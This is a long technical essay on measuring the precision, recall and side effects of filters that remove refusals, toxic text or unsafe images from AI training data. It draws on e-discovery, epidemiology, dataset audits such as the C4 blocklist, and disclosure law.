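In legal document review, the null set is the set of documents that a search leaves out, and elusion is the share of them that is relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set to measure elusion. The defendants offered instead to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs had reason to believe that certain kinds of documents were missing. The judge agreed with the plaintiffs, as CloudNine reported. The defendants' proposal would have worked badly for the plaintiffs, because people who see only the results of a search often cannot tell what it missed.

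Elusion alone is easy to misread. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant has an elusion of only 1%, although its recall is zero. Elusion on OpenOrca is 2.7%, which also sounds low. An article from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic discovery, still says elusion tests are often preferable when relevant documents are rare, because estimating recall takes so many labels. Another article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that an elusion test can overestimate recall unless reviewers also sample the documents marked as relevant.

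Elusion measures the share of remaining rows that are bad, which is mainly what a builder who wants clean training data needs to know. Deleting the 54,004 flagged rows from the two strata of OpenOrca reduces the estimated share of noncompliant rows from 3.8% to 2.7%. A builder who claims to have removed a behaviour also needs recall. Anyone can calculate it from the elusion sample if the builder publishes the filter's precision and the sizes of both strata.

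A recall estimate can also be too high when the sample leaves out items that an earlier stage removed. The order in the chicken case applies only to documents that remain after any keyword search, so its recall estimate excludes relevant documents the keywords missed. The same would happen if a builder used a phrase list to choose rows for an LLM judge and then sampled only the rows the judge had read.

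In its order, the court described an estimated recall of 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also asked whether the missed documents were important or different from those already found. A refusal filter with 80% recall might miss a random fifth of refusals, or it might miss every refusal that contains no apology. In the second case, a model trained on the retained rows could still learn to refuse without apologising, so the builder should read the missed refusals as well as count them.

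#### Validating search terms

Social scientists use keywords to select newspaper articles or social media posts for study. In *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), Stryker and colleagues pointed out that researchers had largely ignored the resulting errors. They proposed measuring the recall and precision of each search phrase, using news coverage of cancer as an example. The true number of relevant articles is the number retrieved multiplied by precision and divided by recall. For example, if a search retrieves 1,000 articles with 80% precision and 40% recall, there are 2,000 relevant articles.

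King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, found that people choose keywords "exceedingly poorly", although most seem to think it easy because they search the web every day. They propose having a computer suggest keywords from the texts themselves and a person choose among them. A classifier learns to recognise the texts that the first search found. When it mistakes other texts for members of that set, those texts may contain words the searcher forgot. A builder could extend a refusal list in the same way, but would still have to test the finished list on new rows. Tice and colleagues' blocklist caught all 230 of its target documents partly because they had used those documents to build it.

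### Correcting a count

Builders sometimes already know a filter's error rates and want to estimate how common the behaviour is from the number of flagged rows. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. It follows from the formula for the share of rows that a filter flags, A = pR + (1 − p)F, where p is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Solving for p gives:

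p = (A − F) / (R − F)

A filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 3,144 of 100,000 rows. The prevalence of refusals is (0.03144 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1.3%. The dataset contains about 1,300 refusals, and the filter missed about 130 of them.

When the target is rare, the prevalence estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, F. If F were 1.5%, estimated prevalence would be 1.9%, and if F were 2.5%, it would be 0.7%. At 3.2% the estimate would be negative, which is impossible. Recall matters much less, since raising it from 80% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 1.5% to 1.2%. A builder who found 8 wrong flags among 400 ordinary answers would have an interval for F of about 1.0% to 3.9%, which is too wide for the correction to be useful.

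The formula also assumes that R and F are the same in the new dataset as in the dataset used to measure them. That is unlikely if the builder takes them from a test on jailbreak responses and applies them to recipes and homework questions.

#### Mistakes in the human labels

The same correction can account for coders' mistakes. Suppose that Glass and Miron's coders correctly identified 95% of noncompliant rows but wrongly marked 1% of compliant ones. The corrected miss rate in the retained sample would be (0.0267 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 1.8% instead of 2.7%. Precision in the flagged sample would rise from 87% to 91%, and estimated recall from 30% to 41%. Small labelling errors matter because compliant rows far outnumber noncompliant ones.

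Grossman argues in *Selected publications* that a well-designed random sample can provide unbiased estimates, and a fair comparison of search methods, even with imperfect labels. This argument is more convincing for comparing methods, which are all scored against the same labels, than for estimating a single filter's recall on a rare target. Having a second coder check the misses would help, but that coder should also recheck some of the rows marked as compliant, because checking only the misses can only lower the estimated number of misses.

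#### Combining model labels with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowing error rates from another dataset. A model labels every row, people label a random sample, and the difference between their labels on the sample corrects the model's total:

estimate = share the model flags in all rows + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

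The human and model labels are both 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a miss counts as +1 and a wrong flag as −1. For example, a model might flag 2.6% of a million rows. In a random sample of 2,000 rows, people might find 44 refusals. If the model flagged 40 of them and also flagged 10 rows that are not refusals, the four misses and ten wrong flags give a correction of −6 / 2,000, or −0.3 percentage points. This lowers the estimate from 2.6% to 2.3%. Its margin of error is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for an estimate from the human labels alone.

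A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. The method does require that the human labels are correct and that the labelled rows are a random sample of the dataset. Even then, the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable if the sample contains very few misses.

Design-based methods extend this to samples that are more likely to include some rows than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues described one for language-model labels in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The method divides each row's correction by that row's probability of being sampled, so the correction for a row with a 1 in 360 chance counts 360 times. The researcher must know these probabilities, and none can be zero.

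The calculation for OpenOrca starts with 54,004 flagged rows, subtracts 7,200 for the 20 wrong flags in the sample and adds 107,000 for the four misses. This gives about 153,800 noncompliant rows, nearly three times the number flagged.

### Cheaper ways to find misses

Most labels in a random sample go to ordinary answers. Builders can find misses faster by looking where misses are likely, but they then need to interpret the results more carefully.

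The rows a classifier misses often score just below its threshold, and those a judge misses are often ones on which its passes disagreed. In OpenOrca, people found noncompliance in 107 of 150 rows where the passes disagreed, compared with four of 150 rows that no pass had flagged. At those rates, collecting 100 examples would require labelling about 140 rows from the first group or 3,750 from the second. But roughly half of the estimated noncompliance outside the flagged set is in rows that no pass flagged, and sampling only borderline rows would miss it. A plain phrase list has no scores, so it has no borderline rows to sample unless it requires several matches.

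*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested its judges in a similar way, using a sample that favoured long refusals and responses without refusal keywords. Such a sample is good for finding the kinds of mistake a judge makes, but its unweighted results don't give the error rates over all responses.

**Pooling several filters.** Different filters miss different rows, so a row that one filter flags and another doesn't is worth checking. To compare two filters, Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling from four strata: rows flagged by both, rows flagged only by the first, rows flagged only by the second, and rows flagged by neither.

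On OpenOrca, WildGuard flagged roughly 216,000 of the rows that no judge pass had called noncompliant. Suppose that 40% of these are noncompliant, along with 0.5% of the other 3.8 million retained rows. A random sample of 1,300 retained rows would then estimate the number of misses to within about 35,000. Labelling 300 of the rows that WildGuard flagged and 1,000 of the rest would narrow that to about 20,000. A simple random sample would need nearly three times as many labels to be that precise. The gain depends on how many of the misses WildGuard flags, which a pilot sample can estimate.

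Misses can also be estimated from the overlap between two filters, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. If one filter correctly finds 800 refusals, another finds 600, and 480 are on both lists, the estimated total is 800 × 600 / 480, or 1,000. Together the filters have found 920, so both missed an estimated 80. This assumes that a refusal found by one filter is no more likely to be found by the other. Two phrase lists that both look for apologies violate this assumption. They tend to find the same refusals, which makes the estimated number of misses too low.

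**Embedding search.** A builder can search the retained rows for embeddings similar to those of known refusals, as von Recum and colleagues did, though this favours refusals that resemble the known ones. For rare targets, Grossman and Cormack suggest a simpler version, searching the null set with new keywords for kinds of documents the first search might have missed. Someone checking a refusal filter could search for "the passage does not", "instead, here is" and "consult a professional".

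A targeted search can prove that a filter missed some rows, but not that it missed only a few. If the search finds 500 misses, the filter missed at least 500 rows, which sets an upper limit on recall, as Blair and Maron's samples did. To estimate the total, the builder can treat the search results as a separate stratum and draw a random sample from the remaining rows. If that sample contains no misses, the calculation should still include the upper limit on the miss rate in those rows. By Grossman and Cormack's figures, finding none in 1,600 rows is consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.23%, which in a corpus the size of OpenOrca could be more than 9,000 rows.

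## What else is removed along with the target

A filter's precision shows how many ordinary rows it removes but not which ones, and they are rarely a random sample of the dataset. A lexical filter's false positives all share words with the target, so a phrase list containing "I'm sorry" removes letters of apology, and a blocklist of sexual terms removes sex education. Classifiers make similar mistakes when they learn to associate harm with words that were common in their harmful examples. Removing correctly flagged rows also changes the mix of a dataset. In OpenOrca, those rows are mostly short answers to long passages. A builder who wants the target gone has to accept that change, but removing wrongly flagged rows has no benefit.

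Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, use HateCheck, a test set in which hateful and harmless sentences share a word, to illustrate the problem. "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. In HateCheck's original tests, four models correctly classified only 18–40% of the harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but almost never mistook harmless swearing for hate. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this difference to models seeing plenty of friendly swearing in ordinary text but few slurs used in solidarity.

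### Differential error

A filter has differential error if its error rates differ between groups of texts, such as texts in different dialects or about different people. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. Averaging many profiles would not remove that error.

One precision figure can hide a large difference between groups. In this invented example, a filter searches web pages in two dialects.

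| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Harmful pages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful pages flagged | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The filter removes harmless pages in dialect B at eleven times the rate in dialect A, although its precision and recall are the same in both. An audit that reported only precision and recall would miss this difference, which arises because prevalence is 1% in dialect A and 10% in dialect B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools such as COMPAS that predict reoffending, shows that when prevalence differs, a tool with equal precision in two groups can't also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

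The same example shows why removal rates are weak evidence that a filter makes more errors on one dialect than another. The filter removes 1% of the pages in dialect A and 10% in dialect B, but most of that gap comes from correct flags. Many audits report only removal rates, because calculating a false-positive rate requires labels for the removed texts.

False-positive rates can also be misleading on their own. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if an audit counts only false positives. A system that flags almost nothing in a language produces few false positives there, but it also misses most of the harmful content. An audit therefore needs to measure recall for each group as well.

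### The C4 blocklist

The best-known audit of a blocklist concerns C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of the web. They deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without this step. The blocklist had removed 7.6% of the documents (395 million fell to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (198 billion fell to 156 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. Long pages were more likely to be removed because a single match was enough to delete a page.

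Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The 31% does not measure the blocklist's precision, because the list also targeted slurs and other offensive language, and a cluster about health can include offensive pages.

Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In random samples of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the flags were correct by this standard, but the filter still reduced the amount of ordinary writing about gay people available to a model trained on C4.

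Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to label each page's dialect of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

These figures are uncertain because the 42% describes pages chosen by a classifier that is itself an imprecise filter. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English judged texts that the same classifier had selected from C4. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with scores above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, because the classifier had largely been matching vocabulary.

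The direction of the result probably holds. Deas and colleagues also used a tool that detects grammatical features, such as "He at home" for "He is at home", and found that the blocklist reduced the frequency of every feature. But the blocklist also removed some pages it was meant to catch. The native speakers judged more texts from the version without the blocklist inappropriate for a language model to generate, although their agreement on this question was poor (kappa = 0.19).

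### Dialect and toxicity scores

Replacing a blocklist with a toxicity classifier may not remove differential error, because the classifier learns from human labels that may contain it. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so part of the problem was in the labels.

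Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons why training data can wrongly associate text by or about minorities with abuse. Annotators who don't know a dialect misjudge text written in it, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with abuse. Validating a filter against labels from annotators who also don't know the dialect would hide their mistakes.

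The error is partly fixable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate speech while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially lowered its false-positive rate on such text, with little effect on overall performance.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied how toxicity filtering affects the resulting model. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, made three filtered versions by deleting documents above different thresholds, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.

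At least three people rated each output in a sample from the models. For the model trained on unfiltered C4, raters were more likely to judge an output toxic if its Perspective score was higher. After strong detoxification, which included filtering the outputs as well as the training data, most outputs scoring above 0.75 were false positives. Part of the reason is that a strongly detoxified model rarely writes anything toxic. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The raters also agreed only moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49).

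Welbl and colleagues also measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Before filtering, loss was almost the same on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised it more on the sentences about women. It also raised loss more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets. These gaps are good evidence that the filter affected groups unequally, but they don't show how much of the effect came from wrongly deleting harmless documents, because the filter deleted toxic ones too.

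### Seven filters on the same web pages

Most audits examine one filter or one corpus, but Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on the same text. They first sorted the methods in 55 technical reports into eight strategies: using only trusted sources, collecting pages that people have recommended, keeping pages that resemble trusted ones, running toxicity classifiers, applying word lists and other rules, blocking whole websites, involving people in building the dataset, and relying on the developer's own safety policy.

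Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 102,820 documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find the names of people in these documents and look up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They divided the people into Western and post-colonial, and counted minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed, averaged over the samples.

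| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
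| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 blocklist removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. FastText and profanity-check had larger ratios, of three or four to one, but removed far fewer mentions. Perspective removed about 0.1% of the mentions of every group, though its recall may also be low.

The blocklist reduced women's overall share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality filter had a much larger effect, raising the share to 24.7%. Quality filters also can't replace harm filters. The Wikipedia quality filter kept about 90% of the sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences.

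Some of the gap between women and men probably comes from correct flags. Among the Western women in flagged sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. But the matched words suggest many errors. The blocklist's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's name, and HateBase's included "married to", which could match a sentence about anyone's spouse.

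Stranisci and Hardmeier could not calculate false-positive rates because they did not have people label the flagged sentences. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One that they would have kept was a harmless description of how to examine a wart, flagged by the FastText classifier. The filters' precision can't be taken as 11.5%, because the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and because the students judged whether removing a sentence was worth the loss rather than whether it was toxic. The kappa for agreement between the students was 0.46.

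#### What disagreement between filters means

Two filters that measure the same thing should flag mostly the same texts. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and FastText flagged 77% of them. This is compatible with all three filters measuring the same kind of harm and Perspective having a stricter cut-off.

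The other two, profanity-check and FastText, flagged similar numbers of sentences, so a stricter cut-off cannot explain the difference between them. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, and they agreed on only about a quarter of the sentences that either one flagged. This is poor convergent validity, so either at least one of them is a poor measure of harm in general, or they measure different kinds of harm.

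The follow-up found a similar pattern among three larger safety models, which developers use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed at a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. On sentences that none of the pretraining filters flagged, about 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the representation of groups. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of harm.

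#### Named people as a proxy for groups

Counting named people is practical but covers only people with a Wikidata entry. Wikidata has more men than women and more Westerners than other people, and most private individuals are not in it. The method also misses references such as "Nigerian women" or "my sister", and it measures who the removed sentences are about, not who wrote them. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the toxicity filters and word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's builders deleted whole pages, so the real losses from a blocklist could be larger than those in the table.

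*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* searched for words describing gender and origin. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates overstate the share of all such mentions that the blocklist would remove from web text, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged.

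*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses people's descriptions of themselves on the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. This links each text to its creator, but the study leaves out race and gender because few pages state them. Self-descriptions, named people and dialect classifiers have different weaknesses, so a gap that appears with all three would be more convincing than a gap with only one.

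### What later corpora changed

Some later corpora don't rely on a list of bad words. RefinedWeb uses a blocklist of websites, and Dolma uses the FastText toxicity classifier, which its builders also tested on several English dialects. The dialect classifier labels 0.12% of the documents in each corpus as African American English, compared with 0.07% in C4 and 0.11% in C4 without its blocklist. The dialect classifier's errors affect all these figures, and the corpora also differ in their sources.

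Newer quality filters may have undone some of this improvement. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. African American English makes up 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

Quality filters also remove some subjects more than others. Lucy and colleagues found that one widely used set of rules removed 47% of pages from websites about women's fashion but 19% from legal ones. Removal rates differed less between regions, at 31% for Eastern Asia and 26% for Northern Europe. Filters meant to keep only English text also sometimes removed English pages from countries where English isn't the main language.

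### When the loss is acceptable

A builder may reasonably accept losing some harmless text to remove the target, especially when the hazard is severe, as with weapons knowledge. Tice and colleagues also found that models trained with and without their broad blocklist performed comparably on capability benchmarks. The case is weaker for swearing and sexual vocabulary because the hazard is milder, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

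A large corpus makes up for removed text only if enough similar text remains. Losing 4% of the mentions of Western women from billions of pages probably harms a model little, but losing 40% of a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus could harm it much more. General benchmarks are unlikely to detect that loss because, as Deas and colleagues point out, they probably contain very little African American English.

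An ablation on the wrongly removed rows would provide better evidence. In an ablation, researchers change one part of a system and measure the effect. Here they would train three models:

- one on the filtered corpus
- one on the filtered corpus plus the rows that the filter removed by mistake
- one on the filtered corpus plus the same amount of other new text, to control for the extra data

Millions of removed rows are too many to label by hand, but a builder could label a few thousand, train a more precise classifier on them, check it against fresh human labels, and restore the rows it classifies as wrongly removed. The tests should include examples of the hazard itself and text by and about the groups most affected by the removal.

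If the second model is no better than the third on that text, the loss was acceptable. If it is better and no more hazardous, the builder should use a more precise filter. If the restored rows bring back the hazard, some of them were not false positives for the builder's purpose, even if they counted as harmless under the codebook.

None of the studies above ran this experiment. Welbl and colleagues compared whole filters, so they could not separate the effect of wrong flags from that of correct ones. O'Brien and colleagues came closer by using a classifier to restore some of the pages their blocklist had flagged, but their tests left out virology and medical genetics.

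## Reporting what a filter removed

Researchers can't test whether wrongly removed rows mattered without knowing which rows the filter removed, and developers rarely publish that information. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found that recent technical reports describe filtering too generally for readers to check.

### What developers disclose now

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives no error rates for safety filtering, but it does give them for two other filters. One finds scanned pages on which the text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself. Such pages are rare, so the researchers sampled more heavily from pages likely to contain repetition and weighted the results to correct for this. They reported that the filter had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and that it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. The other filter,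 which finds blank pages, had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%.

Readers therefore know how well Reflection removed blank pages but not how well it removed sexual content. Sexual content is harder to define, but the same sampling method would work for it.

Some builders release much more. The full and reduced WizardLM datasets were both public, so Willison could find likely mistakes. With *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) released a safety classifier for web pages, the prompt used to label its training data and a long list of harmful phrases. Anyone can read the list or run the classifier on new text.

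### Report cards and datasheets

Maini and colleagues also proposed that every new pretraining dataset come with a Data Safety Report Card, which has two charts. The first shows how a sample of the data scores on a safety scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The second shows how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens.

The second chart has the usual weaknesses of a lexical measurement. The self-harm phrases include "suicide hotline", which will often come from pages that offer help, and the privacy phrases include "passport number", which appears in ordinary travel advice. Maini and colleagues accept that the counts should not fall to zero in text that explains sensitive topics, but the card has no estimate of how many matches are harmful.

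The first chart depends on which tool assigns the scores. In an appendix, Maini and colleagues compare their combined classifier with labels from GPT-4o-mini on about 3,000 web pages. The classifier scored 37% of the pages at 1 or higher, while GPT-4o-mini scored 15% that high. Judged by GPT-4o-mini's labels, the classifier's recall was about 95%, but only 431 of its 1,102 flags were correct, a precision of 39%. The researchers wanted high recall, so they may have found this precision acceptable. But a card based on the classifier's scores would show more than twice as much unsafe text as one based on GPT-4o-mini's, and readers would not learn of the difference from the card.

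Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, an older and broader format, as a standard set of questions for a dataset's creators to answer. The questions cover the data's origin, contents, cleaning and intended uses, including whether the creators kept the raw data. Creators who answer them fully will disclose any filter they used and perhaps share its code. No question specifically covers the filter's precision or recall, so a datasheet can be complete without them.

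### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires error rates for filters on training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. One field covers the removal of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and lists "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples of suitable measures. Providers need to give only a "general description" of the measures they took.

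That field would not cover a filter for refusals, because refusals are legal. Readers also cannot work out how much any filter removed, because providers report the size of their data only after processing, and only as a broad range. The middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission kept the form general partly to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", though providers may disclose more.

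California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to state whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and for what purpose, according to the current text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Earlier versions of the bill, which committees of the California State Assembly and State Senate analysed, required "a description of any cleaning", but legislators weakened this requirement before passing the bill. A developer can probably now comply with one sentence about removing harmful content.

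The statute also does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, as the trade publication PYMNTS pointed out. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, those two companies could influence whether developers report error rates more than the statute does.

EU law is stricter about filters that remove people's posts than about filters that remove training data. The Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content automatically to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). A social network has to publish an error rate for a classifier that deletes comments, but an AI company that uses the same classifier to remove comments from its training data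 does not.

However, copying that provision into the AI Act would not be enough. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that plain accuracy is unsuitable when one class is rare. They also note that the Digital Services Act does not specify which labels to measure accuracy against, which leaves room for poor reporting.

### Clean according to one labeller

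The choice of labels matters even when a filter works as intended. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied how unsafe training images affect image-generation models. They labelled 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard, an image-safety classifier, which marked 96,000 as unsafe. Removing those left a pool with 0% unsafe images by LlavaGuard's labels.

The researchers then ran three other safety classifiers on the pool. Of the images, 14.7% were flagged by at least one of the three, 1.0% by at least two, and 0.1% by all three. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of unsafe images that remained, so "0% unsafe" is accurate only if followed by "according to LlavaGuard". The same applies to text, because toxicity filters also disagree with one another.

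Friedrich and colleagues also show why claims about the data should stay separate from claims about the model. They tested their models mostly on prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures. The model trained on all the images produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the model trained on the LlavaGuard-filtered pool. Training only on images that all four classifiers accepted lowered the rate to 13.6%. Unsafe images that the classifiers missed therefore explain little of the remaining unsafe output, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that models can combine individually safe elements into unsafe pictures.

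Maini and colleagues found that strict filtering could make a model comply with more harmful requests. They trained one model on unfiltered pages and another only on pages that scored 0, then gave both the same safety training and further training on maths problems. The filtered model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had not learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any.

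### Ten items to report

An audit of a filter should begin with the target definition and the codebook, because the same word can have two meanings even within one document. In some of Reflection's biology tests, only an explicit statement of unwillingness counts as a refusal, but its headline safety figure, 88.9% of harmful requests, combines refusals with "pivots".

The second item to report is the exact version of the filter and its matching rules. For a phrase list, the rules include which part of the row the program searches, how it normalizes the text and how many matches it requires. Listing the phrases alone is not enough, because Kashif and colleagues' result depended on a curly apostrophe. For a classifier, the builder should give the model version and threshold. An LLM judge requires the model, the prompt and the rule for combining passes.

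The third item is the number of rows flagged and the number removed. These differ if a person reviews the flags, or if the builder deletes a whole conversation because of one flagged turn. Token counts are also useful when rows vary in length, as they did in C4.

Readers next need the sampling design, including how many rows the coders labelled from each stratum, how the builder chose those rows, and whether the coders knew which ones the filter had flagged. They also need the size of each stratum to weight the labels, because weighting made a large difference to estimated recall on OpenOrca.

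The fifth and sixth items are precision and recall, each with a confidence interval, because neither can be calculated from the number of flagged rows alone. A builder who has not sampled the retained rows should state that recall is unknown rather than omit it, because readers tend to assume that a filter removed nearly everything it was meant to remove.

The seventh item is coder agreement, both for the sample as drawn and after reweighting to the dataset's proportions, since kappa can differ greatly between the two. The builder should include the four cells of the agreement table for each stratum.

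The eighth item to report is the filter's errors by subtype, because the most common kind of target is not necessarily the most important. In Friedrich and colleagues' unfiltered data, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe images added to the model's unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

The ninth item is the change in the dataset's composition, by task, source, language or any other category the builder has. Reflection checked this for a common set of rules for removing low-quality web pages. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of its collections of mathematics, code and science pages, so Reflection wrote separate rules for each subject.

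The builder should publish the removed rows or their hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and identical texts have identical hashes, so someone with the original dataset can use the hashes to find which rows were removed. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the builder also has to explain how the program formatted each row before hashing it.

### A filled-in example

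Suppose that a builder applies a phrase list to a public dataset of 100,000 requests and answers. The audit could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and codebook | Answers that decline the request on grounds of policy, ethics or ability, including unannounced safe substitutes but not "The passage does not say"; codebook version 2 |
| Filter | 41 phrases, version 1.3, with code; searches the first 200 characters of the final answer, ignores capitals and apostrophe style, and requires one match |
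| Rows | 3,000 flagged, 3,000 removed, 97,000 retained |
| Sample | 400 random removed rows and 2,000 random retained rows, mixed; two coders labelled every row without knowing its stratum |
| Precision | 240 of 400, or 60% (95% interval: 55–65%) |
| Recall | 65% (95% interval: about 55–74%), from 20 refusals in the retained sample |
| Coder agreement | In the sample: 98.5%, kappa 0.92; reweighted: 99.2%, kappa 0.86 |
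| Errors by subtype | Recall of 94% for refusals with a stock phrase, 20% for refusals with only a reason, 7% for unannounced substitutes |
| Composition | Letters and emails fell from 2,000 rows to 1,500, a loss of 25%, compared with 2.6% of all other rows |
| Removed rows | Row numbers in the public dataset and a hash of each row |

The recall figure comes from scaling up the two samples. If 60% of the 3,000 removed rows were refusals, the filter caught 1,800. In the sample of 2,000 retained rows, 20 (1%) were refusals, which implies 970 among all 97,000 retained rows. Recall is therefore 1,800 / 2,770, or 65%.

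To calculate agreement, readers also need the coders' original labels. Both coders marked 228 removed rows and 14 retained rows as refusals. They disagreed on 24 removed rows and 12 retained rows, and each coder had marked half of the disputed rows in each group as refusals. After discussion, they counted 12 of the disputed removed rows and 6 of the disputed retained rows as refusals, which gives the final totals of 240 and 20.

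The results by subtype show what the filter was good at.

| Type of refusal | Found in removed sample | Found in retained sample | Estimated caught | Estimated missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a stock phrase | 220 | 2 | 1,650 | 97 | 94% |
| Gives only a reason | 16 | 10 | 120 | 485 | 20% |
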